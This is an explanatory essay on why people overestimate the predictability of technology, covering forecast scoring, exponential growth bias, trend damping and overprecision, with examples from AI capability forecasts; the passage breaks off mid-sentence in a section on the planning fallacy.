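# Why people overestimate how predictable technology is, and the limits of extrapolating its trends

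## What it means to forecast a technology

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and methods will be able to do, when, and how widely people will use them. Governments and companies rely on it to decide what to fund, buy or prepare for. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and assessed its implications. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

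Trend extrapolation is a simpler method that needs no panel. Forecasters assume that a past pattern of change will continue and read future values off it. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, is the usual example. The National Research Council says the method can work well as long as the forces that drove the trend do not change much. People who extrapolate often trust the result more than the record of such forecasts warrants, and detecting this overconfidence requires some analytical tools.

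### Measures, dates and effects

The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as predicting "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. These tasks vary widely in difficulty. Forecasts of technical measures, such as the price of a battery, the speed of a chip, or a program's score on a fixed test, are the easiest to check because anyone can look up the result when the date arrives. Forecasters also usually have past data on these measures to extrapolate from.

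The date of an achievement is harder to forecast. For example, there is no past data to extrapolate from for the first machine that translates a novel well enough to publish, because this hasn't happened yet, and judges may disagree about whether it has when it does. An effect on society, such as a change in employment or economic growth, is harder still to forecast, because it depends not only on the technology but also on prices, laws, habits and how people decide to use it.

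In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society depends mostly on assumptions that no engineer can settle, such as how far ahead it makes sense to predict and what shape technical change takes over the long run. One of their historical cases shows how a forecaster can move from predicting a measured quantity to predicting a broader effect. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, although he had a data series only for coal. Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest for effects of this kind, and weaker for prices or test scores, where data can settle much of the question.

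### Stating and scoring a forecast

A point forecast gives a single value, such as a cost of $60 for a particular battery in 2030. A distributional forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, often as percentiles. If the 20th percentile is $45, there is a one-in-five chance that the battery will cost less than that. Only a distributional forecast shows how sure the forecaster is. For both kinds, the forecast distance is how far into the future the forecast applies.

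Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecaster turns out to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration therefore requires a collection of forecasts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an example with 64 forecasts. The forecaster gave twelve events a 75% chance, and nine of them, exactly 75%, happened. The forecaster was less accurate at the extremes, where two of the eight events called impossible happened and one of the eight called certain did not.

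The Brier score turns a set of probability forecasts into one number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a robot car will pass a certain test this year, 70% that a battery will fall below a certain price, and 20% that a new chip will ship by June. The car passes, the battery stays expensive and the chip is late. Count 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result:

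- car: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- battery: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- chip: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average, 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18, is the Brier score, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the forecaster had rounded these three answers to 100%, 100% and 0%, the squares would have been 0, 1 and 0, and the score would have worsened to 0.33.

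Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *f* the probability they state. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *f*, so the expected score is lowest, and so best, only when *f* equals *p*. Kolassa points out that using absolute differences instead of squares would reward extreme answers, so that someone who believed 70% would do best by stating 100%.

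The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scoring rule that would not encourage forecasters to state anything other than what they thought. He warned that anyone who gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the usual range today. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have done worse, scoring 0.42. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but shown no ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. Good forecasting therefore takes both calibration and the skill to depart from the average when there is reason to.

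Even the best forecasters fall far short of perfect foresight. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of human and machine forecasters. On its index, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. Superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified by their track record, typically score 68.9, ordinary people 62.8, and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. The scores of superforecasters and AI systems are only roughly comparable, because the people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now.

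### Straight lines, doublings and S-curves

Someone who extrapolates a trend has to choose a curve before assigning probabilities. For example, if a quantity was 0.5 four months ago and is 1 today, three kinds of growth fit those two data points equally well.

| Months from now | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
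| 12 | 2.5 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 4 | 64 | 9.1 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each period, here 0.5 every four months, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, here two. After two years the exponential quantity is sixteen times the linear one. People tend to underestimate this gap, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Logistic growth, which follows an S-curve, is proportional to both the current size and the share of the ceiling not yet reached. It starts out almost exponential, is steepest at half the ceiling and then levels off.

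The logistic column differs from steady doubling by 5% after four months, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide, and by a factor of seven after twenty-four months. Forecasters may therefore be unable to tell from early data which curve is right, and they can learn very little from it about where the ceiling lies. Knowing one technology's ceiling would not tell them whether the whole field will level off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose view Fisher and Severini summarise, holds that single technologies level off but that each builds on the last, so a series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth.

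Exponential trends are hard to read on an ordinary graph because the last few points dwarf everything before them, so people usually plot them on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, linear growth as a curve that gets less steep, and logistic growth as a line that starts straight and then flattens. A logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. If a forecast for month twenty-four is 128 and the actual value is 64, the forecast is double the actual value, but the gap on the graph is only as tall as the step from 1 to 2.

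The best-known trend of this sort in AI is in the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists two doubling times for its original set of tasks: 196 days over the whole record and 165 days from 2023 onwards. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 13 and the faster one by about 21. The forecast therefore depends on which period the forecaster extrapolates from, and the trend line gives no basis for choosing one.

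Equal steps on a logarithmic axis can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A period of fast growth on this measure may partly reflect progress through a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

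### Wrong in direction, wrong in width

A forecast of technical change can predict change that is too fast or too slow, and it can also be too confident. Shifting the whole probability distribution corrects the first error, and widening it corrects the second. A forecast may need only one of these corrections.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of that year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for a possible recent speed-up and set the median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities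 (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

It is harder to say whether the range was also too narrow. Outcomes should fall outside a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile four times in ten, so one miss doesn't prove that it was. The size of the miss is better evidence. On a logarithmic axis, 40 hours is about three-quarters of a doubling above the median, and 100 hours is two doublings above it. Cotra gave only three points, so the shape of the forecast has to be assumed. If it was a bell curve on that axis, it left roughly one chance in a hundred for anything over 100 hours, which would suggest that the range was too narrow.

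But the 100-hour figure was itself a guess. METR was running out of long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Even a technical measure, the easiest thing to check, can become imprecise before a forecast comes due.

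Suppose a forecaster gives ranges for twenty quantities and claims 80% confidence in each. Sixteen of the true values should fall inside, but only ten do, with five above their ranges and five below. The ranges are too narrow, but they don't lean towards fast or slow, so shifting them in either direction wouldn't help. Psychologists call this error overprecision. Collins (2018), in *The three faces of overconfidence*, objects to lumping it together with other failings, such as overestimating one's own performance, as "overconfidence". The confusion does particular harm in arguments about technology. People who discover that their ranges were too narrow have reason to widen them at both ends. If they add room only for later dates and smaller changes, they are also making a claim about direction, which needs separate evidence.

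### Capability overhang

Forecasting AI is also difficult because nobody knows exactly what existing systems can do. A capability overhang is ability that a system already has but people have not yet noticed or used. Clark (2022) stressed the unnoticed abilities in *Import AI 310*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. A researcher had collected 137 abilities that appeared in larger language models after smaller ones had done badly at the same tasks. Clark observed that people knew of these only because somebody had built a test for each, and that they could not know how many others they had not thought to test for.

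More recent uses of the term emphasize that people underuse existing AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this gap by comparing subscribers to the same paid plan. It reports that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy. It compares heavy users with typical ones but doesn't measure how much more either group could gain. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, suspected that such talk was a way to avoid admitting that the product had no clear market fit.

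If a model has abilities that nobody has noticed, a better test can make a trend jump even without a new model. Effects on society can also trail far behind test scores when people aren't using the abilities a model has, so a forecast that is right about the scores can be badly wrong about the effects.

The phrase can also be applied figuratively to people, though this is not an established use. A person has an overhang in this sense when they are more confident in their foresight than their demonstrated skill justifies. This reverses the original meaning, in which a model can do more than people realise. Finding the gap requires a record of scored forecasts, which a person does not yet have if all their predictions are about 2050.

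## How people extend a growth trend by eye

Psychologists can collect and score forecasts in an afternoon by asking people to continue a curve generated from a formula, then comparing their answers with the formula's values. Experiments of this kind go back to the 1970s and have repeatedly found that people continue steep growth at too low a rate. Part of the reason is exponential growth bias, a mistake in the arithmetic of compounding. People also tend to forecast less change than the observed trend implies, a habit called trend damping. Damping can improve forecasts outside these experiments because real growth often slows.

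### The 1975 experiment and its model

In a 1975 experiment that later work usually cites first, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people short series of exponentially growing numbers and asked them to extend each series by intuition. One typical series, for an index over five successive years, was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so the index should reach 22,026 after another five years. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

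Wagenaar and Sagaria proposed that people correctly multiply, but by too small a factor. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) sets out the model. If the true series grows by a factor of e^*b* each year, people extend it by a factor of *α*e^(*βb*), where *β* is the share of the growth exponent that a person applies and *α* is a general willingness to give large numbers. Both equal 1 for an accurate forecaster. For most people in the 1975 study, *β* was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

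In the series above, *b* is 1. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, the model gives:

- true growth: a factor of 2.72 a year, or 148 over five years, so 148 × 148 ≈ 22,000
- growth as the forecaster extends it: a factor of 1.22 a year, or 2.72 over five years, so 148 × 2.72 ≈ 403

The forecast is less than 2% of the correct value. It is also lower than a straight-line forecast, which would add the last year's rise of 93 five more times to reach 613. So the common summary that people "think linearly" is only approximate. Raising *α* to 1.1 would lift the forecast to about 650, close to the straight-line result but for a different reason.

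In 2022 a critic argued that this founding experiment was seriously flawed, yet researchers had cited it more and more often for decades. The critic saw this as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics. The 90% figure and the values of *β* from 1975 should therefore carry little weight. The claim that people underestimate exponential growth still holds, because other experiments with different people and questions have found the same thing. The size of the error depends heavily on the task.

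### Later experiments

In a follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth using three, five or seven numbers. A rival theory held that people fit the simplest polynomial curve through the points they see. If so, forecasts should rise with the number of points, because a curve through more points can bend upwards more sharply. For a series running from 3 to 148, the table compares that prediction with the answers implied by the lines Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' responses. The correct answer is about 8,100.

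| Numbers shown | Simplest polynomial | Students' typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

The polynomial theory fits the forecasts made from three numbers, but not those made from five or seven. Seeing more numbers made the students' forecasts worse, as Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted. They reasoned that people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers cover the same range. The fitted *β* was close to zero in all three groups, so the students hardly responded to the growth rate. However, this study is not fully independent support, because it came from the same research programme as the 1975 experiment and used the same kind of series.

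Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses lay almost on a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. This growth had already happened and been widely reported, but some participants may not have known the figures, so the study can't separate poor information from poor arithmetic.

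The figures come from an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021). Students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, read that a country had 974 infections and estimated, without a calculator, how many it would have in 30 days. Half of them learned the daily growth rate and half the equivalent doubling time. The last column below gives the share of the growth exponent that would produce the median answer under the 1975 model with *α* set to 1.

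| Growth, as described to students | Correct answer | Median answer | Answers too low | Implied share of exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% | 0.63 |
| doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% | 1.05 |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.39 |
| doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | 0.80 |

All four shares are well above the 0.2 found in 1975, but the error can still be enormous. At 26% a day, infections double ten times in 30 days, but the median student's answer of 15,000 allowed for only about four doublings. That answer is much closer to the 8,600 reached by adding 26% of the original 974 each day, without compounding, than to the correct figure of about 1 million. In both versions of the question, the share was lower for the faster growth. If that pattern carries over to technology, people will misjudge the fastest-moving fields most.

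The students did even worse at judging the effect of changing the growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. When the question used doubling times instead of growth rates, the median rose to 82,000, and 87% of answers were still too low. Many students gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. Anyone choosing between two trend lines, such as the two doubling times that METR lists for its time horizon, has to make the same kind of comparison.

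Real data are also noisy. In experiments published in 2022, people extended the trends in noisy scatterplots. They were accurate for straight lines but consistently underestimated exponential curves, whether they pointed to a position on the graph or gave a number. A model in which people occasionally mistake an exponential curve for a quadratic one could explain the errors. A quadratic curve also bends upwards, but its percentage growth falls over time, so anyone who makes this mistake will forecast too little growth.

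That explanation partly resembles the polynomial theory that Wagenaar and Timmers rejected, and researchers have long debated how people make these estimates. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, already considered the underestimation well documented and the mental calculation behind it unclear. Forecasters can take the underestimation into account without knowing which calculation produces it.

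### What reduces the bias

Knowing that people underestimate growth is not enough to avoid doing it. Schonger and Sele asked the same students how they thought others had answered the faster-growth question. Among those who had learned the growth rate, 83% believed that most other people's answers were too low, but 90% had given answers that were too low themselves. Among those who had learned the doubling time, the figures were 91% and 67%.

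A warning given before the task may do more. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace, and that cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected those participants' guesses about recent cases. But the message gave the doubling time as well as the warning, so the study can't show which of them helped.

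Breaking a forecast into steps also raises it. In the third study by Lammers and colleagues, all participants knew the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and had to forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who forecast only the final number. People working in steps only had to double the previous number each time, without needing to see that five doublings multiply the starting number by 32.

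People do better when asked how long growth will take to reach a quantity than when asked for the quantity itself. In an experiment reported in Schonger and Sele (2020), *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, two further groups of students had to say how long the country would take to reach a million infections. For the faster growth, the median answer in both groups was 30 days, which was correct. Among those who knew the doubling time, only 21% thought it would take longer. The students were not all just guessing "a month", because their median answers were higher for the slower growth. The correct answer there was about 80 days, and the median was 80 for students who knew the doubling time and 90 for those who knew the daily rate.

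This is easier, probably because the person has to count doublings and multiply once, and the answer is a number of ordinary size. Going from about 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days. This result also helps to rule out trend damping as the cause of the low case forecasts, because students who expected the epidemic to slow down should have given dates that were too late.

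Timmers and Wagenaar had found another way to keep the answer within an ordinary range, which was to reverse the series. People saw 22,026 fall to 403 over five years and had to continue it down to 3. In their experiment with falling series, 35 students either forecast a value or estimated when the series would reach a given level. The median forecaster applied between 54% and 65% of the exponent, and the best quarter were close to correct. The students who estimated dates did better still. Technologists can often describe the same progress as more computation per dollar or as fewer dollars per computation, and these results suggest that people will extend the falling version more accurately.

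People who work with exponential trends usually plot them on logarithmic axes, but the evidence that this improves forecasts is mixed. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, the forecasts were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and at 34% they were still better than with an ordinary axis. At 36% and above, the logarithmic axis had little advantage over an ordinary axis scaled to the data. It still helped compared with an ordinary axis that ran up to 10,000 to make room for a larger outbreak, which made early growth look flat and led to the largest underestimates.

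A logarithmic axis also causes errors. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 students in Vilnius a chart of imaginary infections in three countries. Only 42% could read a value correctly from the logarithmic chart, against 86% from the ordinary one. Many read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it is about 300. When forecasting a number, students using the logarithmic axis went too high and those using the ordinary axis went too low. But 96% correctly judged which of two countries a third would come to resemble when they used the logarithmic axis, against 60% with the ordinary one. A short lesson reduced the difficulties with both axes, particularly for computer science students.

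The choice of chart can change whether people forecast too low or too high, and someone who has learned to distrust low forecasts could overcorrect. Giving people doubling times, or asking them when a trend will reach a given level, seems safer, at least if the trend really is exponential.

### Trend damping

Researchers who study exponential growth bias usually ask people to assume that the growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers, for instance, asked for the value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Nobody can promise this about a real trend, so a low forecast of one may reflect a belief that growth will slow, and that belief may be right.

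Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, compared three explanations of why people flatten trends:

- **Under-adjustment:** people start from the last data point, or from the average of the series, and don't move far enough away from it.
- **Context:** people pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen in the same experiment.
- **Adaptation:** people have learned from life how fast things usually grow, and they pull their forecasts towards that.

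Shallow trends can help distinguish under-adjustment from a pull towards a typical trend. Under-adjustment should always make people forecast too little change, whereas a pull towards a typical trend should make them forecast too much when the trend they see is shallower than typical. Harvey and Reimers call this overestimation of change anti-damping.

In the first experiment, Harvey and Reimers analysed the answers of 662 people who took part online, acting as advisers to a company. Each person saw 20 graphs of sales over 50 past periods and clicked to forecast the next eight periods on each. The forecasts were generally too shallow for curves that were clearly accelerating and too steep for curves that were levelling off. Both errors were larger when the data were noisier.

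The second experiment used straight lines and paid people, with a bonus for accuracy. The steepest line rose by 6.2 pixels per period, and people continued it at 5.4. The shallowest rose by 0.6, and they continued it at 0.9. Under-adjustment can't explain why people continued the shallowest line too steeply. With more noise, the forecasts moved further towards the middle, to 4.9 for the steepest line and 1.2 for the shallowest. People also continued a line with a slope of 3.8 at about 3.3 when it appeared among shallower lines and at about 3.7 among steeper ones.

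These results fit the context explanation, so the third experiment removed the context by showing each of more than 1,200 people a single graph. Harvey and Reimers again found damping for straight and accelerating trends, and a weaker anti-damping effect for trends levelling off. They concluded that people have adapted to a world in which growth usually slows, and that they damp trends steeper than those they are used to.

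This conclusion depends a good deal on the weaker effect, which was not significant when Harvey and Reimers kept every participant in the analysis or when they removed only the most extreme answers. Without that effect, a mixture of the other two explanations could account for the results, with context producing the anti-damping in the first two experiments and under-adjustment producing the damping in the third. Adaptation explains the whole pattern more simply, but these experiments did not measure what growth the participants had encountered in their lives.

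In a 1983 study that Harvey and Reimers discuss, Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. The Israelis damped the trend much less than the Canadians did, which Keren attributed to their having lived through higher inflation.

In the third experiment, people also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when it was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "loss", and the gap grew the further ahead they forecast. Harvey and Reimers lean towards optimism as the explanation, although people may also expect a company to act to reduce its losses.

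### When damping helps and when it misleads

Damping has worked well with ordinary data. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison of statistical forecasts for 1,001 real series, in which flattening the trend made longer-range forecasts more accurate. A later comparison of 3,003 series confirmed this. The first comparison also suggested that forecasters should damp more when the data are noisier or the trend is erratic, and people do instinctively damp more when the data are noisier. Forecasters who know only a series' recent past therefore have reason to expect its growth to slow somewhat.

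Even mild damping greatly lowers a long-range forecast of compound growth. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year, and a forecaster expects the number of doublings per year to shrink by a tenth annually, to 0.9 next year, 0.81 the year after, and so on. The forecast is then a 13-fold increase over five years, compared with 32-fold for steady doubling, and a 58-fold increase over ten years, compared with 1,024-fold. The ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of about 18, which is how much too high the steady-doubling forecast will be if growth slows in just this way, and how much too low the damped forecast will be if growth doesn't slow.

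An average over thousands of series does not show which of these will happen to a particular technology. It is a reasonable starting point for a technology that resembles those series, but a poor guide when there is specific evidence that the causes of rapid growth will last through the forecast period, or when the forecaster's sense of normal growth comes from slower things. Someone used to wages, house prices and car engines will find a yearly doubling abnormal and will tend to forecast more of a slowdown than the evidence justifies.

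The adaptation account therefore predicts that forecasts of unusually fast technologies will be too slow. Recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in that direction, though this alone doesn't show that damping was the cause. The account also predicts that forecasts will be too high for technologies that are levelling off faster than people expect, but the experimental support for this is weaker. If context matters as much as it did in the first two experiments, people who look at steep AI charts every day should damp less than outsiders, and may continue an ordinary trend too steeply.

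Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers who forecast infections, sales or bare numbers by intuition. Professional technology forecasters can avoid the compounding error by using a spreadsheet, but they still have to choose the growth rate, and they may lower it out of habit. It helps to calculate the unchanged trend first, then record any expected slowdown as a separate assumption, with reasons. Others can then see how much of a low forecast comes from the data and how much from the forecaster's sense of what is normal.

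## Why people are too sure of their forecasts

Forecasters who choose the wrong growth rate can still give a range wide enough to include the truth if they know roughly how wrong they might be, but people are poor judges of this. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) asked students 32 questions about compound growth and paid them up to $25 depending on their accuracy. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to a typical student, but students offered an average of only $5.70 for it. By this measure 86% were overconfident, and the least skilled tended to be the most overconfident. Students also offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, which prevents compounding errors only if the user knows how to set up the problem. Using one did not significantly improve their answers.

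Psychologists have found several other sources of overconfidence. Some make people's ranges too narrow, while others push their forecasts in a particular direction. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, short stories and student assignments, so applying it to technology often requires a further inference.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile. For each question, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that in such studies the ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

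Other kinds of overconfidence can reverse. On easy quizzes, for example, people tend to underestimate their own scores. Moore and Healy found that changing how researchers ask for a range can reduce overprecision but doesn't reverse it. This makes overprecision the most consistent finding on overconfidence, at least for general knowledge.

One likely cause is that people ignore extreme cases. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives this explanation and reports that forecasters become less overconfident in their estimates when they have to assign probabilities to extreme outcomes. Someone who expects a battery to cost $60 in 2030 could therefore estimate the chance that it will cost under $20 and the chance that it will cost over $150 before settling on a range.

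Professional economists are also too sure of their forecasts, though not always. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to assign probabilities to ranges of future growth and inflation. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

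*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) compares the economists' squared errors with the variance they expected. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the expected variance, so the economists' ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ranges were slightly too wide on average. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation, good calibration can't be ruled out at any forecast distance. Still, an overall figure such as 23% can hide a large difference between short-range and long-range forecasts.

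For AI, the most direct evidence comes from a survey that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini ran on a personal website in late 2024. Readers made 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities such as the value of the leading AI companies, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. One forecast was of the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have made sure of being right by answering "0% to 100%", but their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half could contain the right answer, whatever it turned out to be (Carlini 2025).

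This check works before the outcome is known. If 90% of the ranges will contain the true value, some value must lie inside 90% of them, but here no value lay inside more than half. A single question is weak evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated people can all be surprised by the same event. But Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the whole survey. For example, some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

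The check would not detect overconfidence in a group that agreed on one very narrow range. The respondents were also volunteers, and Carlini published these results before most answers were known. The results are strong evidence that many respondents gave ranges that were too narrow, but not of how often the answers will fall outside the ranges.

Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in people who dismissed it as a fad. Some people gave an upper limit below 50% on the programming question, although Carlini thought an existing model had probably already passed that level. Their mistake was partly due to out-of-date information. People who thought training a large model might cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion.

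### A past that looks inevitable

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), using a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving one of four possible outcomes, three of which were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

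| Outcome | Average estimate from students told no outcome | Average estimate from students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. For example, students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

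Knowing an outcome can teach people something about what made it likely, so a higher estimate isn't always a mistake. To account for this, Fischhoff asked new students in his second experiment to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the outcome they had read about were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome also overestimated how likely it had seemed to people who did not.

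People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Many events that people had called very unlikely or impossible did happen. Up to six months later, the same people tried to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, and they recalled almost no cases in which something they thought unlikely had occurred.

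Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, argues that seeing past events as predictable makes people worse at forecasting, because if the past holds no surprises, they see no need to revise their ideas about how the world works. He warns that "a surprise-free past may well portend a surprise-full future". In one example, a prison warden gave an overnight pass to a well-behaved prisoner, who then escaped. A newspaper wrote that the prisoner's record showed he could not be trusted. The lesson would then be to refuse passes to prisoners who are obviously going to escape, which is no help because the escape seemed obvious only afterwards. A more useful lesson is that prisoners' behaviour is hard to predict. Similarly, someone who now finds the success of the smartphone obvious may try to spot the next obvious success, when it would be better to allow for more surprises.

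Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of a related 1977 experiment, with 608 participants. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome a probability of about 59% when they answered with hindsight and 49% when they tried to answer without it. This gap is close to the one Fischhoff found.

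*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* raises a problem for the link between hindsight bias and forecasting. After learning the outcome, people remembered their expectations as closer to it than they had been, as usual, but they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before. Fischhoff's argument depends on the past looking foreseeable, which doesn't always accompany a distorted memory. Hindsight could plausibly make people too sure about future technology, but these experiments did not test that.

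Written forecasts guard against faulty memory. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year, she thought AI had clearly proved her wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she went back to her predictions and found that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Plans and the outside view

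In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have found this tendency in many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

In a 1994 study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses:

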